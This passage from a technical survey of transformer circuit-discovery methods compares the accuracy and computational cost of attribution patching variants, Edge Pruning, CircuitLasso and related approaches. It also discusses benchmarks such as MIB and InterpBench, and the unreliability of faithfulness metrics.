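The temperature change contributes less than its prominence in the paper suggests. Edin and colleagues removed each modification in turn while using GIM to score input words, which takes less computation than finding circuits. They then deleted the highest-scoring words and measured how far the model's prediction fell. For Gemma-2-2B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.59. The score dropped to 0.53 without the temperature change, 0.37 without the constant LayerNorm factor, and 0.09 without the halving. Earlier researchers had already proposed the LayerNorm and halving corrections, the two that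 mattered most.

Edin and colleagues acknowledge that both the temperature change and the halving are rough approximations. GIM assumes that a patch moves all the interacting attention scores together, which may be wrong for a particular patch. Dividing by 2 is right only when a component affects both factors equally, but a head may feed mainly the queries or mainly the keys.

### Adding the second-order term

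Zhang and Wang had traced most of attribution patching's error to the curved response of later layers. Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

effect ≈ δ · *g* + ½ δᵀ*H*δ

Here δ and *g* are still the change in value and the gradient, and *H* is the Hessian, which measures how the gradient changes with the value. In the earlier example with sources A and B, A's edge had an EAP score of −7 and a true effect of −5. The missing interaction between its two changes was 2, which equals the second-order term.

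The full Hessian would be far too large to store, but the program needs only the product *H*δ. It computes this by taking the dot product of *g* and δ and running a second backward pass from the result. This raises the total from 4 forward-pass equivalents to 6. The measured time rose more steeply, from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds per prompt on Pythia-410M, because the second backward pass has to go back through the first.

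When δ is large, a single correction can fall short or overshoot. Zhang and Wang also split the change into *K* smaller steps and correct each one, which reduces the leftover error roughly in proportion to 1/*K*². For the saturated attention head, the true fall in Mary's weight was 0.88, and the gradient estimate was 0.02. One second-order correction gives an estimate of 0.10, and five steps give 0.92.

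The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the full range of effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
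| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | 89.5 |

Five steps nearly eliminated the error on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, but hardly reduced it on factual recall, where the corrupted prompts contained a random token. A single step doubled the error in Pythia-410M.

The correction saves less computation than these figures suggest. Each component has its own δ, so correcting one component in isolation takes its own backward pass, which requires about as much computation as two forward passes. Patching that component directly takes one forward pass and has no error. The second-order term therefore saves computation only if one product can be used for every component.

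Zhang and Wang describe such a version, in which all the components change together and each receives its share of *H*δ. But that share includes interactions with the other components' changes. In the example, the joint correction gives A and B scores of −4.5 and −1.5, while their true effects are −5 and −2. EAP-IG with many steps gives the same scores for the same reason.

The second-order term can also help identify unreliable first-order estimates. Dividing its size by the size of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score, where a higher score means a less reliable estimate. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, which attribution patching had ranked 27th instead of 7th, scored 1.32. In Pythia-410M, flagging components that scored above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. However, this flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those flags were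 correct.

Zhang and Wang suggest applying the correction only to flagged components. This saves little computation, since the reliability score already requires the second-order term. The flags are more useful as a list of components to patch. The saturated head would be on that list, with a score of about 4, even though a single correction barely improves its estimate.

Zhang and Wang also scored edges in isolation on six combinations of model and task from the benchmark, in models of up to 2 billion parameters. Five-step correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of the six. Edin and colleagues report CPRs for GIM that are at least as high on the same six combinations. But GIM was worse than plain attribution patching at estimating single heads' effects in 12 of 13 tests. GIM is designed to estimate the joint effect of several changes, so it suits a search for a circuit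 that performs the task but is poorly suited to deciding how much one head matters.

### From nodes to edges

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on neurons and on the parts of attention heads, but for edges they only calculated how much computation it would need. The softmax has to be recomputed separately for each edge into a query or key, which for short prompts multiplies the computation for scoring that edge by (*T* + 1)/2, or 8 for a prompt of 15 tokens. For GPT-3, the computation for scoring all the edges would rise from about 9 forward passes to about 50, which is still negligible next to 128 million real patches.

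They would leave GradDrop out of the edge version because, when a component's direct and indirect effects cancel, the two travel along different edges, which are scored separately. The softmax fix should still help, since saturation affects edges into queries and keys in the same way, but its benefit is less well established for edge circuits than for nodes.

The table gives the computation for scoring every component on one prompt pair in a model with *L* layers. It does not include the dot products for edges or any real patches.

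| Method | Forward-pass equivalents | Error it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4 | None |
| With the softmax fix | Under 6 | Saturated attention |
| AtP* (softmax fix and GradDrop) | Under *L* + 7, or 2*L* + 6 without reuse | Saturated attention and cancelling paths |
| RelP | 4 | Misleading slopes in activation functions and LayerNorm |
| GIM | About 4 | Attention positions that back each other up, LayerNorm rescaling, double counting in products |
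| Second-order term, all components together | 6 | Curvature in later layers, for small changes |
| Second-order term in five steps, all components together | 26 | Curvature in later layers, for larger changes |

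## Are there other ways to find circuits, and what do they cost?

Gradient methods score each edge separately and then build a circuit from the highest-scoring edges. These edges may not work well together, even if each score is accurate. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) instead train the whole circuit at once. Other researchers look for circuits in ordinary runs of the model, without patching or estimating the effect of a patch.

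### A gate on every edge

Edge Pruning gives every edge a gate, which is a number between 0 and 1. An open gate (1) passes on the source node's current output, and a closed gate (0) passes on its corrupted output. If *a*ᵤᵥ is the gate on the edge from *u* to *v*, then *v* receives

Σ [*a*ᵤᵥ*z*ᵤ + (1 − *a*ᵤᵥ)*z*′ᵤ], summed over all earlier nodes *u*

Training changes only the gates and leaves the model's weights fixed. It minimizes the KL divergence between the gated model's output and the full model's, plus a penalty for leaving too many gates open. On GPT-2 small, training takes 3,000 steps of 32 prompt pairs each. The target number of closed gates rises steadily over the first 2,500 steps, and after training the program rounds each gate to 0 or 1.

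Rounding gates to 0 or 1 would do damage if many of them settled near 0.5. To prevent this, the program adds random noise to each gate at every training step, stretches the result to the range −0.1 to 1.1, and clips it to between 0 and 1, so that many gates land exactly on 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each node a gate that closes all its outgoing edges together, because training with edge gates alone tended to leave too many edges.

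Each step computes new gradients with all the other gates at their current settings, so training can account for combined effects. If two heads back each other up, closing the first head's gate does no harm, but the second head's gradient then grows and keeps its gate open. The finished circuit contains one of the two heads, as it would with ACDC, and which one can depend on chance. When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the training from 12 random starts, the circuits were about equally large and faithful, but any two typically shared only 50% to 70% of their combined edges.

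### Minutes of training

The table compares circuits that contain about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges (1,100 edges). The task is indirect object identification, with 30 sentence patterns. A lower KL divergence means a more faithful circuit. All runs used one NVIDIA H100 GPU.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 in 5.2 hours | 0.88 in 11.3 hours | Not run |
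| EAP | 3.47 in 21 seconds | 3.66 in 43 seconds | 3.78 in 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 in 46 minutes | 0.22 in 49 minutes | 0.20 in 51 minutes |

Guessing between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than guessing. It had some advantage because it trains on the quantity that the table reports. But its circuits also had larger logit differences than the other methods', and the test examples were separate from the training examples. On simpler tasks, such as the same problem with a single sentence pattern, the three methods' results were closer.

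Edge Pruning's time hardly changes with the number of examples because the number of steps is fixed. Each step runs the full model on both prompts in each pair, then runs the gated model forward and backward, which takes about 5 forward-pass equivalents per pair. With 3,000 steps of 32 pairs, the total is 480,000 forward-pass equivalents. For 200 pairs, EAP needs about 840 and patching every edge needs 6.5 million.

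For 100,000 pairs, EAP needs about 420,000 forward-pass equivalents, nearly as many as Edge Pruning. The two should therefore have taken about the same time, but EAP took four times as long, probably more because of the software than the method.

### Thirteen billion parameters

Bhaskar and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They trained one circuit on prompts with only an instruction and another on prompts with three solved examples.

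| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Trained on instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Trained on examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit contained less than 0.04% of the model's edges and came within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. But a circuit can have similar accuracy and still answer some prompts differently. The instruction circuit gave the same answer as the full model 90% of the time on a true-or-false task.

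The researchers concluded from the 653 shared edges, 35% of the edges in either circuit, that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. In GPT-2 small, even circuits for the same task differed substantially when training started from different random gates. Without repeated runs on CodeLlama, it isn't clear how much of the difference between its two circuits comes from the prompts.

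A circuit of 1,000 edges is also hard to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues had a hypothesis for only a small part of it, a pair of heads that seem to link each "and" or "or" to the values on either side.

Each CodeLlama run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or 1,120 GPU-hours. Patching every edge for the 3,840 training examples would take about 60 times as much processor time, or nearly 8 years on one processor at 10¹⁴ operations per second. EAP would take about 6 minutes on the same processor. Real runs are slower than such estimates.

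Arithmetic accounts for very little of Edge Pruning's 1,120 GPU-hours. The run had 6,000 steps, and even if each GPU processed its own example at every step, the calculations would take only about 9 GPU-hours at the same speed. Most of the remaining time was probably spent moving data between processors. An ordinary transformer keeps one running sum per token, but gates give every node a different mixture of the earlier outputs, so the program has to store all those outputs separately. In CodeLlama-13B, that means up to 1,641 vectors per token.

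For GPT-3, mixing the outputs would take more computation than running the model. Each gate needs about as much arithmetic as an EAP dot product in the forward pass and twice as much in the backward pass, which adds about 27 forward-pass equivalents to the usual 5. If 3,000 steps of 32 pairs were still enough, training on 15-token prompts would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 45 hours on one processor. With overheads as large as CodeLlama's, it would take several thousand GPU-hours. That is far more than EAP needs, but patching every edge would take two centuries of processor time.

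### Starting from attribution scores

Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method such as EAP first to reduce the work. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, tried this on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They used EAP with a low threshold to remove the least promising edges, then trained gates on the remaining edges. Each final circuit had about 6% of the model's edges.

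| Method | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | Not reported | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 seconds |
| EAP, then Edge Pruning | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning alone and found a circuit of about the same quality. The saving is modest because every training step still runs the whole model, even when few edges remain.

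The hybrid also kept all four S-Inhibition heads, some of which EAP dropped when it produced a small circuit by itself. Gu and colleagues think EAP dropped them because the heads work together, so each one scores low individually. The low scores may depend on the set-up, since Nanda's early attribution experiment ranked some edges from these heads among the highest. A low threshold keeps such heads but leaves more edges for the slow stage, and the researchers had not yet looked for the best setting.

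Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used attribution scores to set the gates' starting values rather than to remove edges. They ranked the absolute EAP-IG scores within each layer and gave higher-ranked edges a higher chance of starting open. Training could still open a low-ranked edge, so it could correct attribution errors.

Starting this way, they trained for 1,000 steps. On GPT-2 small, with 20 prompt pairs per step, that is about a fifth of the computation in the original Edge Pruning runs. This excludes the search for good settings, which required repeated training to test four learning rates, several sparsity targets and other choices.

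They also averaged the edge scores from EAP and two forms of integrated gradients, and tried a hybrid that added the trained gates to this average. The table gives CPR, the benchmark score that is higher when a circuit performs the task better.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, indirect object | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
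| Gates started from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Hybrid average | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

Training the gates helped considerably in GPT-2 small but made almost no difference in Qwen. None of the combinations matched the full model's behaviour more closely than EAP-IG, whose average CMD was 0.03. GIM, which needs no training, scored higher than all of them on both Qwen tasks. The scores come from different evaluations, so small gaps mean little, but the gap on multiple choice is large.

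*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), the organisers' report on the competition, found no clear winner because the best method depended on the measure. It did not compare running times. The entries from Mondorf and colleagues had no results for the two largest models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Nikankin and colleagues tested their entry on Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the EAP-IG scores and changed only how edges were selected from them. They resampled the training examples and discarded edges whose scores changed sign, reserved part of each circuit for edges with positive scores, and used an optimisation program instead of adding the best edge one at a time. On indirect object identification in Llama-3.1-8B, CPR rose from 2.08 to 2.39. On multiple-choice questions it rose from 1.05 to 1.22, but CMD worsened from 0.14 to 0.45. Better edge selection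 can thus improve a circuit's performance without gate training, but it can also make the circuit less like the full model.

### Following the largest contributions

Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes method needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. It starts at the model's final representation of the last token and works backwards. At each node, it keeps the incoming vectors that contribute most to the sum, then repeats this at their sources.

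A vector's contribution depends on how close it is to the sum. Let *y* be the sum and *z* one of the vectors in it. The score is

max(‖*y*‖ − ‖*y* − *z*‖, 0)

where the bars mean adding up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The program then divides each score by the total. If (3, 1) and (1, 0) add up to (4, 1), their scores are 4 and 1, so their shares are 80% and 20%. A vector of (−1, 0) would score zero because it points away from the sum.

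For the indirect object identification and Greater-Than tasks, the routes in GPT-2 small included most of the heads that earlier researchers had found by patching. They also included heads that are active on almost any prompt, because a head can contribute a lot to the residual stream without helping the model choose between Mary and John. Ferrando and Voita removed these general heads by comparing the routes with those for prompts containing three different names. The method can run on a single prompt, but isolating one behaviour still requires a comparison with other prompts.

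It also treats attention weights as constants, so a route can show that a Name Mover head copied "Mary", but not how the S-Inhibition heads directed its attention there.

In the published speed comparison, information flow routes took 5 seconds and ACDC took 8 minutes. The advantage over EAP is at most about fourfold, because information flow routes need one forward pass plus the scoring, while EAP needs about four passes. Mondorf and colleagues tried including information flow routes in their combined scores but dropped them because the results were clearly worse than EAP-IG's.

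The largest model Ferrando and Voita used was Llama 2-7B, which they ran on 1,000 sentences of web text. They measured which components were important for different kinds of words and found, for example, that this depends strongly on whether a token begins a word or continues one. The method's simplicity makes it practical, but the study looked at general patterns and didn't test whether the routes through the model form a faithful circuit for a task.

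### Splitting each activation in two

Contextual decomposition, which Hsu and colleagues adapted to transformers, follows one head's influence forward through the model. It splits the head's output into its average over a reference set of prompts and the deviation from that average, and labels the deviation "relevant". A rule for each kind of module then determines how much of the module's output is relevant.

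For a matrix multiplication, the program multiplies the relevant and irrelevant parts by the same weights and divides any constant term between them in proportion to their sizes. Attention is harder because it multiplies queries by keys. Suppose a query is 4, of which 3 is relevant, and a key is 3, of which 2 is relevant. Their product is 12, and the program counts 3 × 2 = 6 of it as relevant and the other 6 as irrelevant.

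The two parts always add up to the true value, so Hsu and colleagues describe the method as free of approximations. But the division is still a convention, and a relevance score is not the effect of a patch. Removing the relevant parts of both numbers would leave a query of 1 and a key of 1, so the product would fall by 11, not 6.

The search first finds the heads most relevant to the model's output, then the heads most relevant to those, and so on. At the end of each round it removes heads that the circuit doesn't need. In tests on indirect object identification, Greater-Than and docstrings, its average AUC against the circuits found by hand was 0.97. The search took seconds, about as long as EAP, and did slightly better than EAP on the first two tasks. It was especially good at finding backup heads and heads that make the right answer less likely.

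In larger models, the running times would probably no longer be similar. Each decomposition takes about as much computation as a forward pass, and the search needs one decomposition for every head in every round. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, but GPT-3 has 9,216. A single round on GPT-3 could therefore take the equivalent of up to 9,216 forward passes per prompt, compared with about 13 for EAP. Reusing computations from earlier layers would reduce this number, while treating each token position separately would multiply it. Hsu and colleagues treated positions separately for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the largest model they tested.

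The method's circuits contain only attention heads, and the score for one head's effect on another measures the size of the effect but not whether it helps or hurts. A model with a new kind of module also needs a new rule. The method still requires some prompt design, since the reference averages for indirect object identification came from sentences with three random names.

### Regression on recorded activations

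CircuitLasso, from Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, treats circuit discovery as a statistics problem. It records the model's activations on many prompts and tries to predict each later activation from the earlier ones. If *x*ⱼ is a later activation and *x*ᵢ an earlier one, it looks for weights *A*ᵢⱼ that minimise

Σ (*x*ⱼ − Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ)² + λ Σ |*A*ᵢⱼ|

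The first term is the prediction error over all prompts. The second penalises every nonzero weight, so most weights become exactly zero, and the rest form the circuit. This method, called lasso regression, needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward pass.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on 17 cases from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They measured error as the number of missing edges plus the number of wrongly included ones.

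| Method | Mean error | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |

CircuitLasso was about twice as fast as EAP and three times as fast as EAP-IG, and its error was between theirs. A nonlinear version lowered the error to 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long, which made it slower than EAP-IG in most cases.

None of these methods was very accurate. Sixteen of the cases were synthetic, and their true circuits averaged only 3.3 edges, so an empty circuit would have had a mean error of 3.3. CircuitLasso's mean error on these cases was 2.3, EAP-IG's was 2.2 and EAP's was 3.1. Most errors were missing edges. CircuitLasso found about 40% of the true edges in an average case, EAP-IG 49% and EAP 30%.

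The timings may not hold for large models either. EAP-IG took only 1.5 times as long as EAP, although five steps should take about four times as much computation. Fixed overheads probably took up most of the running time in such small models. Yin and colleagues also assume in their theoretical comparison that EAP-IG needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which is actually what EAP needs.

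Even on that assumption, CircuitLasso isn't always faster. It averages activations over all tokens before the regression, so the regression takes no longer for long prompts, but its computation grows with the square of the number of places in the model that it covers. For a model with GPT-3's dimensions, covering the attention and MLP output of every layer, the paper's formula guarantees that CircuitLasso is faster only for prompts longer than about 2.7/√ε tokens, where ε is how far the solution may be from the best one. If ε is 0.0001, that is about 270 tokens.

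CircuitLasso's larger reported savings come from an experiment on sparse autoencoder features, which are learned directions that often match a single concept. A classifier had to predict people's professions from their biographies without relying on gender, although gender and profession were linked in the training data. The researchers identified important features, inspected them and removed those that represented gender. They compared CircuitLasso with SHIFT, a procedure by Marks and colleagues that selects features by their estimated causal effects.

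| Model | CircuitLasso | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 36.5 seconds | 257.6 seconds |
| Gemma-2-2B | 47.2 seconds | 371.2 seconds |
| Gemma-2-9B | 107.4 seconds | 908.4 seconds |

On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso was 8.5 times as fast as SHIFT, and the resulting classifier was right 81.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% for SHIFT. The speed comparison excludes the time spent manually inspecting features, 59 for CircuitLasso and 71 for SHIFT. But CircuitLasso only had to predict the profession from the features of a single layer, and Yin and colleagues say this was not "a multilayer circuit learning experiment". The only feature circuit they traced through several layers was in GPT-2 small.

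Regression also can't distinguish causation from correlation. Suppose one early head drives both head B and a later head C, and B has no effect on C. B's activation may still predict C's well, so the regression can produce an edge between them, even though patching B would leave C unchanged. In the GPT-2 small circuit, a feature for hunger and thirst had an edge to a feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occurred in the same sentences. They advise against reading the weights as causal effects, so an edge that matters to an explanation still has to be tested by patching.

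### How far each method has gone

Only Edge Pruning has produced a tested circuit for a task in a model with more than 10 billion parameters. Researchers have either applied the other methods only to small models or used them for something simpler on larger ones.

| Method | Main drawback | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | Long training and heavy memory use | CodeLlama-13B |
| EAP, then Edge Pruning | Cannot recover edges that EAP removes | GPT-2 small |
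| Gates started from EAP-IG | Repeated training to find good settings | Qwen-2.5-0.5B |
| Information flow routes | Ignores what determines attention | Llama 2-7B, for general patterns |
| Contextual decomposition | Needs a rule for each kind of module | GPT-2 small |
| CircuitLasso | Finds dependence, not causal effect | Gemma-2-9B, for one layer |

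## How can a circuit be checked when the right answer is unknown?

For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a researcher can compare a new circuit with the 26 heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found by hand. Nobody has found a circuit by hand for Boolean expressions in CodeLlama-13B, or for almost any behaviour of a larger model. Researchers instead train small models to contain a circuit chosen in advance, and score circuits in ordinary models by how well those circuits reproduce the model's behaviour.

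### Building a model around a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits. Compiled models also have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, so a method that works on them may not work on a trained model. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers, using compiled models as blueprints. Of these, 85 follow short programs, such as one that reports what share of the characters so far are x's. The other follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification.

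The training has three requirements:

- On ordinary inputs, the model must give the right output.
- If the trainer replaces the value of a component inside the circuit with its value from another input, the output must change exactly as the program's output would.
- If the trainer does the same to a component outside the circuit, the output must not change.

The third requirement was new. Without it, components outside the intended circuit often performed part of the computation. Training took one to eight hours per model on a single GPU, and the main models had to pass every swap test on separate data.

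On 16 of these models, EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly. But the models are tiny. The one for indirect object identification has six layers with four heads each, and about 1,100 edges. Each model also performs only one task, so its components don't have to serve many purposes at once the way a language model's components do.

The known circuit is also correct only when components outside it are replaced with their values from other inputs. Training uses this kind of replacement, so a component outside the circuit can still add a constant that the model relies on. Setting that component to zero removes the constant and may break a circuit that is correct by design.

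### A benchmark of ordinary models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which earlier sections used to compare GIM and Edge Pruning with EAP-IG. It covers four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The largest has 8 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as GPT-3. The benchmark also includes a fifth, specially trained model whose circuit is known.

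The four tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. A circuit is worth scoring only if the model is reasonably good at the task, which leaves 11 combinations of model and task.

The benchmark scores a series of circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share *k* of the edges, the two measures are

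CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

CPR is therefore the average faithfulness over all sizes, and CMD is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, so a lower CMD is better. The table averages the published scores over the 11 combinations. Its last column gives the AUC for recovering the edges of the known circuit.

| Method | CPR | CMD | AUC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
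| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended internal values | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching of nodes, with integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | Not listed | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Random edges | Not listed | 0.72 | 0.44 |

EAP-IG leads clearly on CPR, but EAP almost matches it on CMD with a quarter of the passes. Patching every edge was feasible only on the smaller models. It had the best CMD on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, 0.02, but its CMD on the same task in Qwen was 0.49. On the known circuit, its AUC was 0.28, worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because it used fewer examples and tested edges one at a time, whereas building a circuit removes many at once.

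Later entries did better on some combinations. On CPR for indirect object identification, Arad and colleagues list Mondorf and colleagues' hybrid average first in GPT-2 small and Nikankin and colleagues' edge selection first in Llama-3.1-8B. A third team, which scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges, got a CPR of 2.24 in GPT-2 small but only 0.35 in Qwen. Unlike these three teams' methods, GIM was tested on all 11 combinations. Its average CPR of 2.13 is higher than any in the table, although its developers ran that evaluation themselves.

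### How to read the scores

A CPR of 0.35 is close to failure. A circuit that recovers nothing until it contains more than half of the edges gets about 0.25, because the full model always has a faithfulness of 1 and the benchmark draws a straight line between the last two sizes. Such a circuit has a CMD of 0.75, close to the 0.72 for random edges.

The same arithmetic gives large circuits most of the weight. Circuits with more than 20% of the edges make up 80% of the integral, and circuits with less than 1% make up only 1% of it. In Llama-3.1-8B, 1% of the edges is already about 16,000. A method could therefore be much better than others at finding circuits small enough to read, but rank barely higher.

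The two measures are also computed on different circuits. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. If the average faithfulness is 3.20, the average distance from 1 is at least 2.20, so one series of circuits can't have both scores. The benchmark must select edges differently for each measure, presumably by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. The circuits with a CPR of 3.20 favour the right answer about three times as strongly as the model does, so they describe the model poorly.

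### Faithfulness depends on the test

All these scores rest on faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that survives when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had corrupted the model in the same way. They then retested the 26-head circuit for indirect object identification, which had originally scored 87%, and changed one choice at a time:

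| Choice | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Corrupting edges instead of whole nodes | Much higher |
| Using values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Corrupting every token position, even those where the circuit uses a component | Lower |
| Averaging over more prompts to get the replacement values | Higher |
| Taking the ratio for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

The median score was well above 100% with edges and specific token positions, the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Miller and colleagues point out that seeing such a score might have led Wang and colleagues to include different edges.

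The order of averaging matters because some prompts have very small logit differences. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.4 and 0.4. Averaging first gives 1.9 / 2.05, or 93%. Taking the ratios first gives 85% and 400%, which average to 243%. In the actual data, a few prompts had ratios in the tens of thousands of percent.

Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a circuit made of edges has to be tested by corrupting edges. The type of replacement value has no single right answer, because it partly defines the task. If the replacements are zeros, the circuit for indirect object identification has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, but if they are averages over similar sentences, the circuit only has to choose between the names.

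This also explains an odd result for ACDC. In the two compiled models, it had recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced edge values with zeros, but not when it used values from corrupted prompts. One of the models computes the share of x's, and an edge in its reference circuit carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt of equal length, so swapping in another prompt's value changes nothing, while a zero destroys the information. The earlier scores for corrupted prompts had therefore been measured against a reference circuit suited to zeros. Miller and colleagues made a second reference circuit for replacements from other prompts, and ACDC and two other methods then recovered both models' circuits perfectly.

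### When the worse circuit scores higher

Even if researchers agreed on one test, they could still choose the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compares pairs of circuits of equal size. It computes each circuit's faithfulness from the KL divergence on 100 prompts, then scores its behaviour on 100 new prompts. The behaviour score is the share of the circuit's answers that match the full model's or, on Greater-Than, the share that are correct. The paper counts a pair as misranked when the circuit with the higher faithfulness has the lower behaviour score.

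The first experiment used circuits that researchers had already worked out instead of running a discovery method. It replaced some of their components at random and compared the altered versions with each other. When the faithfulness test used values from other prompts, it misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on four tasks in pretrained language models. When it used zeros instead, the misranking rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness gave a correct year 25.5 percentage points less often on average.

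Among circuits that EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask-training method found, the rate was 13.2% to 24.4%, even when the replacement values came from other prompts. The proposed cause is that corrupting everything outside a circuit gives the components inside it inputs they would never normally receive. Restoring selected normal values corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 persistent cases.

KL divergence measures the whole distribution, while the behaviour score depends only on the top answer, so they can rank two closely matched circuits differently without either being wrong. The behaviour test also corrupts the rest of the model, so it measures the mechanism only indirectly. These differences make part of the effect less worrying, but some gaps are far too large to be near ties, and the zero-replacement results are a good reason not to select circuits by that test alone.

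### The same task with new prompts

A circuit that describes how a model performs a task should stay roughly the same when a researcher draws new prompts for that task. Méloux and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B by resampling the prompts 100 times and searching for the circuit again each time. They found that the circuits were highly unstable, and they recommend that every study report how much its circuit changes under resampling.

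Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of this instability to EAP-IG itself. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient along the path by the total change in a node's output. This treats the output as if it moved at a constant speed, which it generally doesn't. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change that happens during that step:

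score of (*u*, *v*) = Σ *g*ᵥ(*k*) · (*z*ᵤ(*k* + 1) − *z*ᵤ(*k*)), summed over the steps *k*

An example adapted from their proof shows the difference. A node's output rises from 0 to 5/3 while the input moves along the path in three equal steps:

| Step | Change in output | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

CEAP adds the contributions and gets 0.67, the true effect. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gets 1.11. If a second node has a true effect of 1 and a constant gradient, both methods correctly score it at 1, so EAP-IG wrongly ranks the first node above the second. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks nodes correctly when the metric is a sum of separate contributions. A transformer's metric usually isn't such a sum, so the guarantee doesn't extend to whole models.

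The experiments compared CEAP with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. They used four sets of 1,000 prompts per task and measured how many edges the circuits from different sets shared. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, but they were not consistently more faithful.

CEAP is as efficient as EAP-IG on small models but not on very large ones, though Wu and colleagues describe the two as equally efficient. EAP-IG saves work by averaging the gradients before scoring the edges. CEAP can't do this because it needs a dot product for each edge at every step. With five steps on GPT-3, CEAP takes about as much compute as 61 forward passes, and EAP-IG about as much as 25. With the 200 steps used in the paper, CEAP would take about 2,400 and EAP-IG about 610.

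### The same task in different words

Better scoring doesn't help when prompts use different sentence patterns. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence patterns fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially but shared almost no edges with circuits from the other group.

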